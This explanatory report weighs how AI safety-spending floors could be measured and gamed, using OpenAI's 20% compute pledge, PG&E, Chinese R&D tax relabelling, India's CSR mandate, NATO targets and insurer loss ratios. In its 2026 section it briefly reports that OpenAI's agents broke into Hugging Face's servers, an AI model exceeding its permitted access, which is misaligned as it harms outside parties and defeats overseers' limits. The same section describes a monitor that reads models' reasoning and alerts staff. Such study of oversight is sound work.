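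The auditor makes the smallest error in this example because an auditor can examine budgets, interview staff and ask what the company would have done without the law. But two competent auditors could still disagree. If a developer with a $10 billion research budget claimed $2 billion of mixed projects like the code checker, one auditor might accept $600 million and another $1.4 billion. The choice of auditor would change the developer's safety share by eight percentage points, which is more than a 5 percent minimum requires in total.

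A regulator could reduce uncertainty about what counts as safety work by combining methods. It could use a short list for the clear cases, have auditors examine only the largest mixed projects, and count half of the spending on the rest. This flat rate would overcount safety spending in some projects and undercount it in others, but a company could not raise the rate by hiring a more lenient auditor.

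## Whether promised safety money is spent on safety: OpenAI and a gas utility

A company can promise resources for safety and then use them for something else, even when everyone agrees on what safety work is. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute for safety, and outsiders still cannot say for certain whether it has kept the promise. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, spent less on gas pipeline work than it had collected from customers for that purpose. Auditors could measure the shortfall because a regulator had the power to inspect the company's accounts.

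### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023) to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to working out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who was then the company's chief scientist, wrote the post. They were starting a team to work on the problem and hoped to solve it in four years.

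The base was therefore the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that the company did not disclose in the post. "Secured" could include chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The purpose was fairly narrow, because the new team's work would be in addition to existing work to make models like ChatGPT safer. The four years end in July 2027.

The post is less clear about who would get the compute. In it, OpenAI called the new Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

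### What the team received

The team no longer existed by May 2024. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the team had never received anything close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. His sources were about six people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more chips between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute. The sources said executives routinely turned down the team's requests, although it was using far less than 20 percent. The team published an experiment in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

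The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said that it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to get chips for it. If this account is right, the promise depended heavily on Sutskever's standing in the company. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the start, in which case OpenAI may never have set the compute aside.

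Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted to focus more on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

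Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people close to a disbanded team may judge its treatment harshly. But their account fits what Leike said under his own name. The sources also had good reason to stay anonymous, since OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that it would change it. The public learned about the refused requests only because several people were willing to risk their jobs or their shares.

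### Twenty percent of a growing total

One source told Kahn that the team never learned how to calculate its 20 percent of compute. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

For example, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of chip time in the first year of the pledge and its total tripled every year, which is slower than the recent growth of Anthropic's compute bill.

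| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of July 2023 compute each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 20% of July 2023 compute each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20% of all compute each year | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 |

The most generous reading requires 40 times as much compute as the least generous. Some people took the pledge in the generous sense in 2023, and the South China Morning Post ran a headline saying the project would "eat" a fifth of OpenAI's compute power. The words "secured to date" are strong evidence against that reading. Most people would probably understand the pledge to mean a fifth of July 2023 compute, but that is only 0.7 percent of the total by the fourth year of this example.

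Under the least generous reading, OpenAI could also have provided one unit a year for three years and 17 in the fourth, in which case nobody could have shown a breach before July 2027.

In April 2026, a New Yorker profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that the team had received 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT’s Head Honcho* (2026) discusses the profile. If the figure refers to OpenAI's compute in spring 2024, and that total was two and a half times what the company had when it made the pledge in July 2023, the team would have had 2.5 to 5 percent of the July 2023 amount. That falls clearly short if the pledge meant 20 percent a year for this team, but the top of the range would just satisfy a promise of 5 percent a year.

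### From one problem to all safety work

OpenAI described the pledge differently after the team was gone. In August 2024, Altman said the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company, and that it had said so the previous July. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reports that he also said the US AI Safety Institute would get early access to OpenAI's next model, and that he asked current and former employees to raise concerns. In a letter to US senators that summer, OpenAI said the commitment had always been meant for safety work across the company, not for a single team.

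OpenAI wrote in the original post that it expected many teams to contribute, which supports its last point. But it also described the effort as an addition to what it was already doing for its current models, so the post does not support counting all safety work.

Altman's version had no end date and no longer calculated the 20 percent from the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. Read literally, it promised more compute than before, because a fifth of OpenAI's current compute grows as the company does. But it could also be easier to meet, because existing safety work could count toward it. In the second year of the example, OpenAI has 300 units of compute. If it already uses 54 for testing, content filters and other safety work on current products, it needs only six more to reach 20 percent, and none of those has to go to the problem that Leike and Sutskever set out to solve. The 2023 wording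 would have required 20 new units for that problem.

An audit of total safety spending would miss this relabelling, because all 60 units might really be safety work. To catch it, an auditor would have to compare the spending with the purpose OpenAI first announced.

### The shifts of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI used the 20 percent figure again, for a different purpose. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published in TIME, reported that the company paused some frontier training and moved resources towards safety after its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July. OpenAI also expanded monitoring of its most capable models. The new system reads a model's written reasoning, watches its internal state and passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff cannot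 clear it in that time.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the system uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors. OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute goes to monitored inference. If the share were a tenth, monitoring would add only 2 percent to the total. Even if OpenAI ran nothing but monitored inference, monitoring would take up a sixth of its total compute (20 units out of 120). The figure therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI has kept its 2023 pledge.

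The next month, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that 5 to 10 percent of the company's compute had moved to safety. This is closer to a safety share, but it describes the increase rather than the total. A developer that moves 5 percent of its compute to safety might end up with a share of 6 percent or 20 percent, depending on its starting share.

| Date and speaker | Figure | Share of what | For what |
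|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, OpenAI | 20% over four years | Compute secured by that date | Aligning superintelligence |
| August 2024, Altman | At least 20% | Computing resources | Safety across the company |
| August 2026, OpenAI | About 20% | Inference compute under monitoring | Monitoring |
| September 2026, Chen | 5 to 10% | Compute | Safety |

In the example, OpenAI's compute grows to 2,700 units in the pledge's fourth year, which began in July 2026. Five percent of that for a full year is 135 units, more than the 80 that the natural reading of the pledge required over all four years. OpenAI could therefore still meet the letter of its 2023 promise before July 2027, if enough of the compute went to aligning superintelligence. But the work would have come up to three years late, after the company had built much stronger models, and would have lost much of the advantage that Gan's equations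 give early research.

On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted work on the model to more secure environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Allocations to other classes of model rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that total use across the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2 percent.

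OpenAI takes this as evidence that compute remains valuable and is put to other uses when new controls are introduced. For someone designing a spending floor, it is a warning that slowing one project does not by itself shift chips to safety research. Some of the other models may have been used for safety work, but a breakdown by model class cannot show whether they were.

Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30, postponing the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic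 pushes next AI model to January*.

These transfers are better evidence than a relabelled budget, because the first group came mainly from teams that train and run models. An auditor could check the group's old and new jobs against personnel records. But the company's aims also include protecting its trade secrets, which it would have wanted to do anyway.

A headcount is also hard to convert into a share of resources. If the hypothetical developer from the first section moved 150 of its 4,000 employees to safety, the safety share of its staff would rise from 10 to almost 14 percent. At the average cost of its existing safety staff, the move would add $75 million a year to safety spending, less than 1 percent of its research budget. It could still matter a lot if those 150 people included the developer's best engineers. A six-week delay doesn't show how much Anthropic spends on safety either,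 because the chips could train or run other models during the delay, as most of OpenAI's did in August.

### Pipeline money that did not reach the pipelines

PG&E's customers had paid for safety work in advance. Every few years, PG&E forecasts its costs, California's Public Utilities Commission approves an amount the company may charge, and customers pay it through their bills. The company does not usually have to spend each sum on the item in the forecast. A utility may need to move money after a storm, for instance, and if it finds a cheaper way to do a job, its shareholders can generally keep the saving until the commission next sets rates.

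This arrangement rewards both efficiency and skipped work. Suppose the commission approves $100 million to inspect 500 miles of pipe, and the company spends $90 million. The company may have inspected all 500 miles for $180,000 a mile instead of the planned $200,000, or it may have inspected 450 miles at the planned rate and left 50 uninspected. Shareholders gain $10 million either way, and a regulator who sees only the spending cannot tell which happened.

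On September 9, 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco. Eight people died, and the fire destroyed 38 homes. The commission then hired Overland Consulting to compare what PG&E's rates had allowed for gas transmission since 1996 with what the company had spent on it.

The auditors found that PG&E had spent about $39 million less on operations and maintenance than its rates allowed, and about $93 million less on capital projects, such as replacing old pipe. They also calculated that from 1999 to 2010 its gas transmission and storage business took in about $430 million more than it needed to earn its authorised profit. PG&E could therefore have done all the approved work, and more, without raising bills.

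PG&E disputed the comparison. Its rates often came from negotiated settlements that did not set a separate budget for every kind of work, so even in this closely regulated industry the auditors had to infer some of the approved amounts. Newspapers reported that the company had diverted more than $100 million of safety money to profits and bonuses. The accounts support the diversion more strongly than they support where the money went, because a company mixes money from many sources and nobody can trace a particular bonus to a particular missed repair.

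The audit also does not prove that underspending caused the explosion. Federal investigators traced it to a badly welded seam in a section of pipe that PG&E installed in 1956, and found that the company's records wrongly described the pipe as seamless. PG&E might have spent another $132 million on inspections somewhere else. The money would have done the most good at San Bruno if PG&E had used some of it to correct its records.

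In 2015 the commission penalized PG&E $1.6 billion for breaking safety and record-keeping rules, not for underspending as such. The total included $850 million of pipeline safety work that shareholders had to fund. The commission would have had a much weaker case if it had found only a shortfall in spending, because the company was largely free to shift money between uses.

California has since made such moves easier to see. In 2014 the commission decided that large utilities should file regular spending accountability reports, and in 2019 it set detailed requirements for them. The companies compare approved and actual spending on safety, reliability and maintenance, and explain the larger differences. Where possible they also compare planned work with completed work, which helps show whether a company spent less because it saved money or because it skipped inspections. A 2017 state law requires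 gas and electricity companies to notify the commission each year if they redirected money approved for these purposes.

A utility can still spend less than it planned if it gives a reason, and it writes the explanation itself. The reports also arrive after the utility has spent the money, but much sooner than an audit of 15 years of accounts following a disaster.

### What accounts would have shown at OpenAI

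PG&E's auditors could compare approved amounts, some of which they had to infer, with a record of actual spending. Outsiders can't make that comparison for OpenAI because the company has not published how much compute it had secured by July 2023, a yearly schedule for using a fifth of it, or how much its alignment researchers received.

If OpenAI had stated the promise as a number of chip-hours each quarter, an auditor could have found a shortfall by the end of 2023, while the team still existed and Sutskever was still at the company. The team's refused requests for chips would have been particularly useful evidence, because the accounts would show the same low figure whether the team had few ideas or was denied chips. A lack of ideas would suggest that 20 percent was too much for the team to use well, while refused requests would suggest that executives preferred to use the chips elsewhere.

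OpenAI seems able to keep such records. It already budgets compute by quarter, and its August figures list chips by class of model, week by week. Adding a category for alignment research would raise the usual disputes about what counts as safety, but they could hardly explain the gap between 20 percent and 1 or 2 percent for a single named team.

Getting access to spending records is the harder problem. PG&E is a regulated monopoly, and its commission can demand its books. No agency has comparable power to check how much compute OpenAI uses for safety. OpenAI was also spending its own money, so no customers could complain that they had paid for research they did not get. Anthropic, which sold its first shares to the public in November, now has to publish audited accounts, but nothing requires those accounts to separate safety from other research.

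OpenAI's existing duty to report on its mission could give the public a little more information about its safety spending. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment that it would publish an annual report on its progress towards making AI benefit everyone. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) wants the first report to give specific numbers for the money, staff and technology OpenAI provides to its Safety and Security Committee, so that outsiders can track them over time. The committee can delay a model's release, and its chair testified that it had formally done so twice. But its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff.

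Those numbers would cover the committee's oversight, not research by OpenAI's safety teams. The same report could state how much of the compute pledged in July 2023 has gone to aligning superintelligence, which would let outsiders judge the pledge before it ends in July 2027.

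## Whether a quota raises real spending: Chinese research, Indian companies and NATO

OpenAI and PG&E are single companies, so it is hard to know what either would have spent without its promise. China and India have applied spending ratios to thousands of companies, so researchers can compare companies affected by a rule with similar ones that aren't. NATO has set ratios for countries and publishes what they spend. Real spending rose in all three cases, but part of the reported increase was relabelling, and some Indian companies that had been generous before the law reduced their spending.

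### China's research threshold

Under its InnoCom programme, China taxes a company's profits at a lower rate if the company spends a large enough share of its sales on research and development. InnoCom rewards companies for reaching a threshold rather than punishing them for missing it, but like a safety-spending floor, it gives them a strong reason to raise the ratio they report.

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied the programme using tax records covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year. Before 2008, a company that spent 5 percent of its sales on research could pay 15 percent tax on its profits instead of 33 percent. A 2008 reform cut the ordinary rate to 25 percent and set a different spending threshold for each size of company.

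| Annual sales | Research spending needed, as a share of sales |
|---|---|
| Under 50 million yuan | 6% |
| 50 to 200 million yuan | 4% |
| Over 200 million yuan | 3% |

Suppose a company with 300 million yuan in sales and 30 million in taxable profit spends 2.9 percent of its sales on research. It pays 7.5 million yuan in tax. If it reports another 300,000 yuan of research, it reaches 3 percent and its tax falls to about 4.5 million, a saving ten times as large as the extra research it reported.

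In 2011, unusually large numbers of small companies reported research spending at or just above 6 percent of sales. Medium-sized companies bunched at 4 percent and large ones at 3 percent, and no group bunched at another group's threshold. Large foreign-owned companies already paid low tax rates before 2008 and did not bunch, but they began to bunch at 3 percent after the reform took away their special rates. This is strong evidence that the tax cut caused the bunching.

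To measure the response, Chen and colleagues drew a smooth curve using companies far enough from the threshold that the programme should not have affected them. The curve showed how many companies would have reported each research share without the tax cut. They estimated that the programme raised reported research in 2011 by about 25 percent among large companies in the affected range, 17 percent among medium-sized ones and 10 percent among small ones.

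Many companies close to the threshold did not take part. InnoCom also required them to employ enough graduates, sell enough high-tech products and pass a special audit. About half of the large companies that could have raised their research spending to qualify in 2011 stayed out, as did about 80 percent of the small ones.

### Real research and renamed office costs

Chinese accounting rules list research under administrative expenses, along with office salaries, business travel and equipment. A company can therefore relabel part of a manager's salary as research without changing its total administrative expenses.

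Chen and colleagues used this to look for relabelling. If companies at the threshold had only added research, their other administrative costs should have stayed about the same. Instead, those costs dropped abruptly at each threshold, by 0.8 percent of sales for large companies, 1.3 percent for medium-sized ones and 1.4 percent for small ones. For a large company, the drop equals about a quarter of the research spending it needed to qualify. The researchers found no similar drop when they tested each group at the other groups' thresholds.

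They found no sign that companies understated their sales or moved costs from outside the administrative category. Inventing a purchase is risky in China because the tax authority keeps records of invoices between companies and their business partners. Renaming a real expense is safer, since the invoice is genuine.

Companies that chose to take part differed from those that did not, so the drop in office costs alone does not show how much research was fake. Chen and colleagues built a model in which each company weighs the tax cut against the cost of research, the cost of certification and the risk of being caught relabelling. They simulated 30,000 companies and adjusted the model until it reproduced the bunching, the drop in office costs and the differences in productivity. In the fitted model, relabelling made up 24.2 percent of reported research on average, ranging from about 4 percent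 for the company at the 10th percentile to 42 percent for the one at the 90th. Companies with few good research projects relabelled the most.

Real research rose too, by 16.4 percent at the median participating company. Suppose the company in the earlier example reports exactly 9 million yuan of research, relabels the average share and raises its real research by the median amount. About 2.2 million yuan of its reported research is relabelled and 6.8 million is real, up from 5.9 million before. Its reported research has risen by 3.1 million yuan, but its real research by less than 1 million. This calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median. But relabelling accounts for about a quarter of this company's reported research and more than two thirds of the increase, so the 24 percent figure could easily mislead a regulator.

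Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling a company's real research would raise its productivity by 9 percent, which is within the range found in studies of other countries. By their equation, a 16.4 percent increase would raise productivity by about 1.4 percent. Relabelled research adds nothing to productivity, so anyone who trusted the reported figures would conclude that Chinese research was less effective than it was. Similarly, if AI developers subject to a spending floor relabelled other work as safety, reported safety spending would rise without much effect on risk, and critics might wrongly conclude that safety research does not work.

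Office costs could have fallen for innocent reasons, such as companies starting to record research they had previously filed under administration, or moving staff from offices to laboratories. Chen and colleagues tested this by assuming that a quarter of the drop was real, and their other main estimates barely changed. They did not test a much larger share, so 24 percent is best taken as a good model estimate rather than a count of false entries.

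### Larger rewards and thinner audits

Companies relabel more of their other spending as research when the reward is larger. In simulations with a 6 percent threshold, cutting the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent increased the relabelled share by almost ten percentage points. A bigger tax cut also attracted companies with worse research opportunities. An AI safety-spending floor with very large fines would probably have a similar effect, because a developer with few good safety projects would have more reason to disguise other work as safety work.

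Chen and colleagues also compared InnoCom with an American-style tax credit, which pays companies for each extra unit of research. They measured how much tax revenue each policy cost relative to the real research it produced.

| Policy | Relative cost in lost tax |
|---|---|
| InnoCom | 2.5 |
| Tax credit, no relabelling | 0.15 |
| Tax credit, with about the same relabelling as InnoCom | 4.13 |

The two policies cost the same when companies relabel about 14 percent of the research they claim under the credit. Relabelling is likely to be easier under a credit, because any company that does research can claim it and auditors must spread their time across all of them. InnoCom companies apply in advance, so auditors can concentrate on them. This is a reason to be wary of the proposed American tax credit for AI security, although a few frontier developers would be easier to audit than thousands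 of manufacturers.

Whether InnoCom was worth its cost depends on how much other companies gain from the research. If they gain nothing, the programme slightly reduces welfare, mostly because companies waste money on certification and relabelling. If they gain as much as other studies have estimated, the programme raises welfare by about 0.27 percent, even with a quarter of the reported research being false.

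### India's 2 percent rule

In 2013 India became the first country to set a minimum for what companies spend on social projects. The law applies to any company with net profit above 50 million rupees (about $770,000 at the time), sales above 10 billion rupees or net worth above 5 billion rupees. As Dharmapala and Khanna (2016) explain in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, such a company must aim to spend at least 2 percent of its average profit over the previous three years. Spending on education, health, the environment, the arts and many other causes counts, but ordinary business costs, employee benefits and support for political parties do not.

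The 2 percent rule began as a "comply or explain" duty. A company that spent too little had to give its reasons, though the law did not make clear who would judge them. A company that gave none faced a fine of 10,000 rupees for the first day and 1,000 for each day after that, or 374,000 rupees for a full year. Responsible officers faced the same fine. A company with an average profit of 1 billion rupees was supposed to spend 20 million on social projects, so its fine for a full year was less than 2 percent of what it could save by spending nothing. Two years after the law took effect, 37 of India's 100 largest companies were spending less than 2 percent, according to Columbia Business School.

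The government has since replaced explanations with penalties. In July 2019 the finance minister announced that breaking the rule would become a crime, then reversed the decision five weeks later. Since January 2021, companies have had to transfer unspent money to a public fund, or to a special account if they need it for a continuing project. A company that fails to do so owes a penalty of twice the missing amount or 10 million rupees, whichever is less. A company that withholds 4 million rupees therefore owes 8 million, while one that withholds 500 million owes only 10 million, or 2 percent of the missing amount. A similar cap in an AI law would give the largest developers the least reason to comply.

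### The generous companies cut back

*The impact of mandated corporate social responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2018), the published version of the study, found that large companies moved towards 2 percent from above and below. The 2016 version gives the figures for 55 of India's 100 largest companies, which had to disclose their social spending for both the year before the law took effect and the year after.

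| Spending in 2014 | Companies | Average share of profit, 2014 | Average share of profit, 2015 | Total, 2014 (rupees) | Total, 2015 (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 billion | 22.6 billion |
| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 billion | 13.0 billion |

Together the companies spent 16 percent more, but for every 100 rupees that the low spenders added, the high spenders cut 40. The floor partly became a ceiling, though the high spenders' average stayed a little above 2 percent.

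High spenders might have cut back anyway, since a company that spends unusually heavily one year is likely to spend less the next. Dharmapala and Khanna tested this with the companies that began between 1 and 2 percent. The typical company in the sample spent about 1 percent, so this group's spending should have fallen if companies were just returning to normal, but it rose by 0.4 percentage points. The number of companies spending almost exactly 2 percent also jumped. The evidence is still thin, because only ten companies started at or above the minimum and the law covered all the large companies, which left none for comparison.

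*Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Rajgopal and Tantri, 2023) studied the same question over a longer period and reached a similar conclusion. Tantri (2023) summarises the results in *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy*. Over the five years before and after the law, companies that had spent less than 2 percent of profit raised their average from 0.7 to 2.2 percent, while those that had spent more cut theirs from 10.8 to 3.6 percent.

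The fall from 10.8 to 3.6 percent makes the law look more harmful than it probably was, because generous companies too small for the law to cover also cut their spending sharply. The generous companies it did cover each cut 7.9 million rupees more than these smaller ones, or about 30 percent of what they had spent before. This difference is a better estimate of crowding out, although it would be too low if the law also made giving less attractive to companies it did not cover.

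Reports of the study disagree about total spending. Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022), based on an earlier draft, claims that the law reduced it. Tantri reports that it rose by 82 percent as many companies began to give. The later figure is more convincing. It fits the increase that Dharmapala and Khanna found among large companies, and the 33 percent decline that Columbia Business School cites was among companies that had already been spending heavily. India's law therefore raised total spending, even though it reduced spending by those companies.

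### Why generosity lost its value

Before the law, a company that paid for schools or clinics stood out from its rivals. Once every large company had to pay for something similar, customers and investors had less reason to be impressed. An Indian executive quoted by Columbia Business School said of charitable giving that "now it's just about legal compliance". Another said that boards had begun to ask whether a project counted under the law instead of what it would do. The law also added paperwork, and Tantri suggests that companies may have found it hard to divide a project into compulsory and voluntary parts.

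Former high spenders on social projects increased their advertising by almost 25 percent. According to Tantri, the extra advertising cost about as much as they had cut from those projects. It seems to have been a poor replacement, since their operating costs rose without any increase in revenue, and their share prices and performance declined. This supports the idea that their giving had partly been a way to win customers.

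Dharmapala and Khanna found the opposite trend among all the companies the law covered, with fewer of them advertising at all after it took effect. The two results are consistent if companies that had given little paid for their new social projects out of marketing budgets, while companies that had given a lot moved money back into marketing. A company could also sponsor a school programme under its own brand and count it towards the 2 percent. *Beyond disclosure* raises a worse possibility, that unwilling companies could route the money through opaque channels that benefit their own managers or shareholders.

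Share prices are weak evidence that investors expected the spending to be real. In August 2010, when the government's plan for a compulsory 2 percent first became public, companies just above the profit threshold lost about 3 percent of their value compared with companies just below it. If investors had expected companies to comply by relabelling existing spending, prices should hardly have moved, because relabelling costs almost nothing. The fall was concentrated among companies that did not advertise and so had no marketing budget to relabel. But share prices are noisy, and a difference this large could have arisen by chance about 7 percent of the time.

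Frontier developers have a similar reason to do voluntary safety work. Anthropic's reputation for caution, for example, attracts some customers and recruits. If a law made every developer report a 5 percent safety share, a company at 8 percent might no longer stand out, especially if its rivals' 5 percent was mostly relabelled spending. A public ranking of safety shares could preserve some of the advantage.

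### NATO's 2 percent target

In 2014, NATO leaders agreed that members spending less than 2 percent of GDP on defence would aim to reach that level within a decade. Only three members met the target at the time. NATO's August 2025 estimates show every member with armed forces reaching it that year. The European members and Canada raised their combined defence spending from about 1.4 percent of GDP to about 2.3 percent, an increase of more than half before counting economic growth.

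Much of this increase was real. NATO counts defence spending under a common definition and reports personnel and equipment spending separately. It also has a guideline that a fifth of defence spending should go to major equipment, which a country cannot meet by counting more pensions.

The target gave governments a number to aim for, but it probably deserves only part of the credit, because they acted mainly when they became frightened. In 2021, seven years after the pledge, the European members and Canada were still spending only about 1.7 percent of GDP. Some of the rise by then came from the pandemic, which raised defence ratios in 2020 by shrinking economies. Most of the increase followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and American threats to stop defending members that spent too little added to the pressure.

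Fear also affected whether countries stopped at the minimum. In the 2025 estimates, Belgium, Spain, Portugal and Luxembourg were at 2.00 percent and Italy was at 2.01, which resembles the bunching in China. Poland, which borders Ukraine, was at about 4.5 percent. Italy had been at about 1.5 percent a year earlier, and it closed the gap partly by counting spending it had previously left out, such as some of its coast guard. NATO's definition allows this for forces that have military training and equipment and could deploy under military command. The new total may therefore be legitimate, but it does not mean that Italy's defences grew by a third in a year.

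### Five percent and a bridge to Sicily

At their June 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO's members pledged to raise defence and security spending to 5 percent of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5 points must be core defence spending under the existing definition. Up to 1.5 points can go to a much looser category that includes protecting infrastructure and computer networks, preparing civilians for emergencies, promoting innovation and strengthening the defence industry.

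Suppose a country with a GDP of €1 trillion spends €20 billion on core defence and €12 billion on ports, emergency services and cybersecurity that fit the loose category. As soon as it adopts the new definition, it can report 3.2 percent instead of 2 percent without spending anything more. To reach 5 percent, it needs another €15 billion for core defence but only €3 billion for the loose category. The pledge therefore requires €18 billion of new spending, although the difference between 2 and 5 percent of GDP is €30 billion.

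Italy's plan for a €13.5 billion suspension bridge across the Strait of Messina, between Sicily and the mainland, became the best-known test of the loose category. Italian governments had wanted the bridge for decades, mainly for transport and economic development. In 2025 the government also described it as important for moving Italian and allied troops, and ministers suggested that it could count towards the NATO pledge. That September the American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, objected to counting bridges with no strategic military value. Italy's infrastructure ministry replied that the state had already funded the bridge and that using defence money for it was not on the agenda.

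Italy's Court of Auditors then stopped the project for a different reason. In October 2025, it refused to register the government's approval of the bridge, partly because of European environmental and procurement rules. At the start of 2026, the bridge still lacked the approval it needed for main construction, although ministers said they would press ahead. NATO has therefore not had to decide whether a finished bridge would count.

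The sums are smaller than the publicity suggests. If Italy spread the cost of the bridge over eight years, it would spend about €1.7 billion a year, or 0.08 percent of GDP. That is only about 5 percent of the roughly €33 billion a year that Italy can count under the loose category. The rest could come from roads, networks and emergency services that attract no attention.

NATO's split still has an advantage over a single 5 percent target, because spending on bridges cannot count towards the 3.5 points for core defence. A cap on how much monitoring and security can count towards an AI safety-spending floor would work in a similar way.

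Spain rejected the larger number. Its government said it could provide the forces NATO had asked for by spending 2.1 percent of GDP, but NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said Spain would need to spend 3.5 percent. The same dispute between input and outcome rules arises for AI, but it is easier to settle for defence because NATO can eventually check whether Spain has the promised troops and equipment.

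### Baselines, definitions and auditors

A regulator needs figures from before a rule takes effect to tell how much spending the rule added. These figures barely exist for most Indian companies. Dharmapala and Khanna also studied almost 4,000 companies between 2012 and 2015, and found that the law made covered companies 33 percentage points more likely to report any social spending. But most companies did not have to disclose this spending until 2015, and the researchers counted missing figures as zero. A company that had funded a clinic for years without disclosing it would therefore appear to have started when the law did. Covered companies also spent more, and this result holds when the researchers use only companies that disclosed figures. But most of those companies had chosen to disclose before 2015, so they may not be typical. If an AI law introduced safety reporting and a minimum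 for safety spending in the same year, regulators would have the same difficulty telling new spending from newly reported spending.

The rule's definitions of neighbouring categories matter as well as its definition of safety. Chen and colleagues could detect relabelling because tax returns also showed office costs, the category from which companies moved expenses into research. A report that listed only safety spending would hide such a move. Suppose a developer had to report safety research, monitoring, security, post-training and other research separately. If safety research rose by $1.9 billion in a quarter when the other categories together fell by the same amount, an auditor would know to check for relabelling. The developer might really have moved researchers and chips to safety research, but it would have to show which ones.

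The Chinese method would not work on its own for AI. It depends on data from thousands of companies, and a pattern among five or ten frontier developers could easily be chance. Auditors would also have to examine each developer's projects, with enough access to compare what staff did before and after the developer reclassified the spending.

The auditor's incentive to find relabelling also matters. Before 2008, local science officials certified Chinese companies for InnoCom. The reform gave the job to the national science and finance ministries and the tax bureau, which loses revenue when a company qualifies falsely. Companies still relabelled about a quarter of their reported research under the stricter system. In India, a committee of the company's own directors monitors the spending, so nobody involved gains much by finding that a project should not count.

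NATO members report their own spending, but they have a reason to check one another, because a country that counts a bridge as defence leaves more of the real defence work to its allies. AI developers under the same spending minimum would have a similar reason to expose a rival that met it by relabelling other spending as safety, provided they could see what the rival had counted.

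## Whether meeting the ratio serves its aim: American health insurers

Quotas raised real spending in China, India and NATO, but higher spending is only a means to an end. Since 2011, American health insurers have had to spend a minimum share of premiums on care. The share rose at insurers that had been below the minimum, mostly because their medical costs went up. Congress had hoped to bring premiums down, but these insurers' premiums hardly changed.

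### The medical loss ratio

The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform often called Obamacare, sets a minimum medical loss ratio for insurers. This ratio is the share of premiums that goes to medical benefits instead of overhead or profit (Kirchhoff, 2014, *Medical Loss Ratio Requirements Under the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*). An insurer must reach 80 percent on policies for individuals and small employers and 85 percent on policies for large employers, or refund the difference.

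The official formula, in eCFR's *Formula for calculating an issuer's medical loss ratio*, also counts spending on better care and leaves out taxes:

ratio = (medical claims + quality improvement) / (premiums − taxes and fees)

The formula also adjusts premiums for payments that compensate insurers with sicker customers. An insurer calculates the ratio separately for each of the three markets in each state. Since 2014 it has used a three-year average, so one unusual year matters less.

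The regulation includes a worked example, which FindLaw reproduces. An insurer has $185,000 of premiums after taxes and adjustments and a ratio of 75 percent, so it has spent $138,750 on care and quality improvement. It sells to individuals, so it needed to reach 80 percent and owes its customers a refund of 5 percent of $185,000, or $9,250. A customer who paid 1 percent of the premiums gets 1 percent of the refund, or $92.50.

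Congress stated its aims in the law's headings, which appear in the U.S. Code and include *Bringing down the cost of health care coverage* and ensuring that consumers "receive value for their premium payments". Callaghan, Plummer and Wempe, in *Health Insurers' Claims and Premiums Under the Affordable Care Act*, describe the intended effect as lower premiums, with less money going to overhead and profit. But an insurer can raise its ratio either by charging less for the same care or by spending more on care for the same premium, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

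### How higher costs can pay

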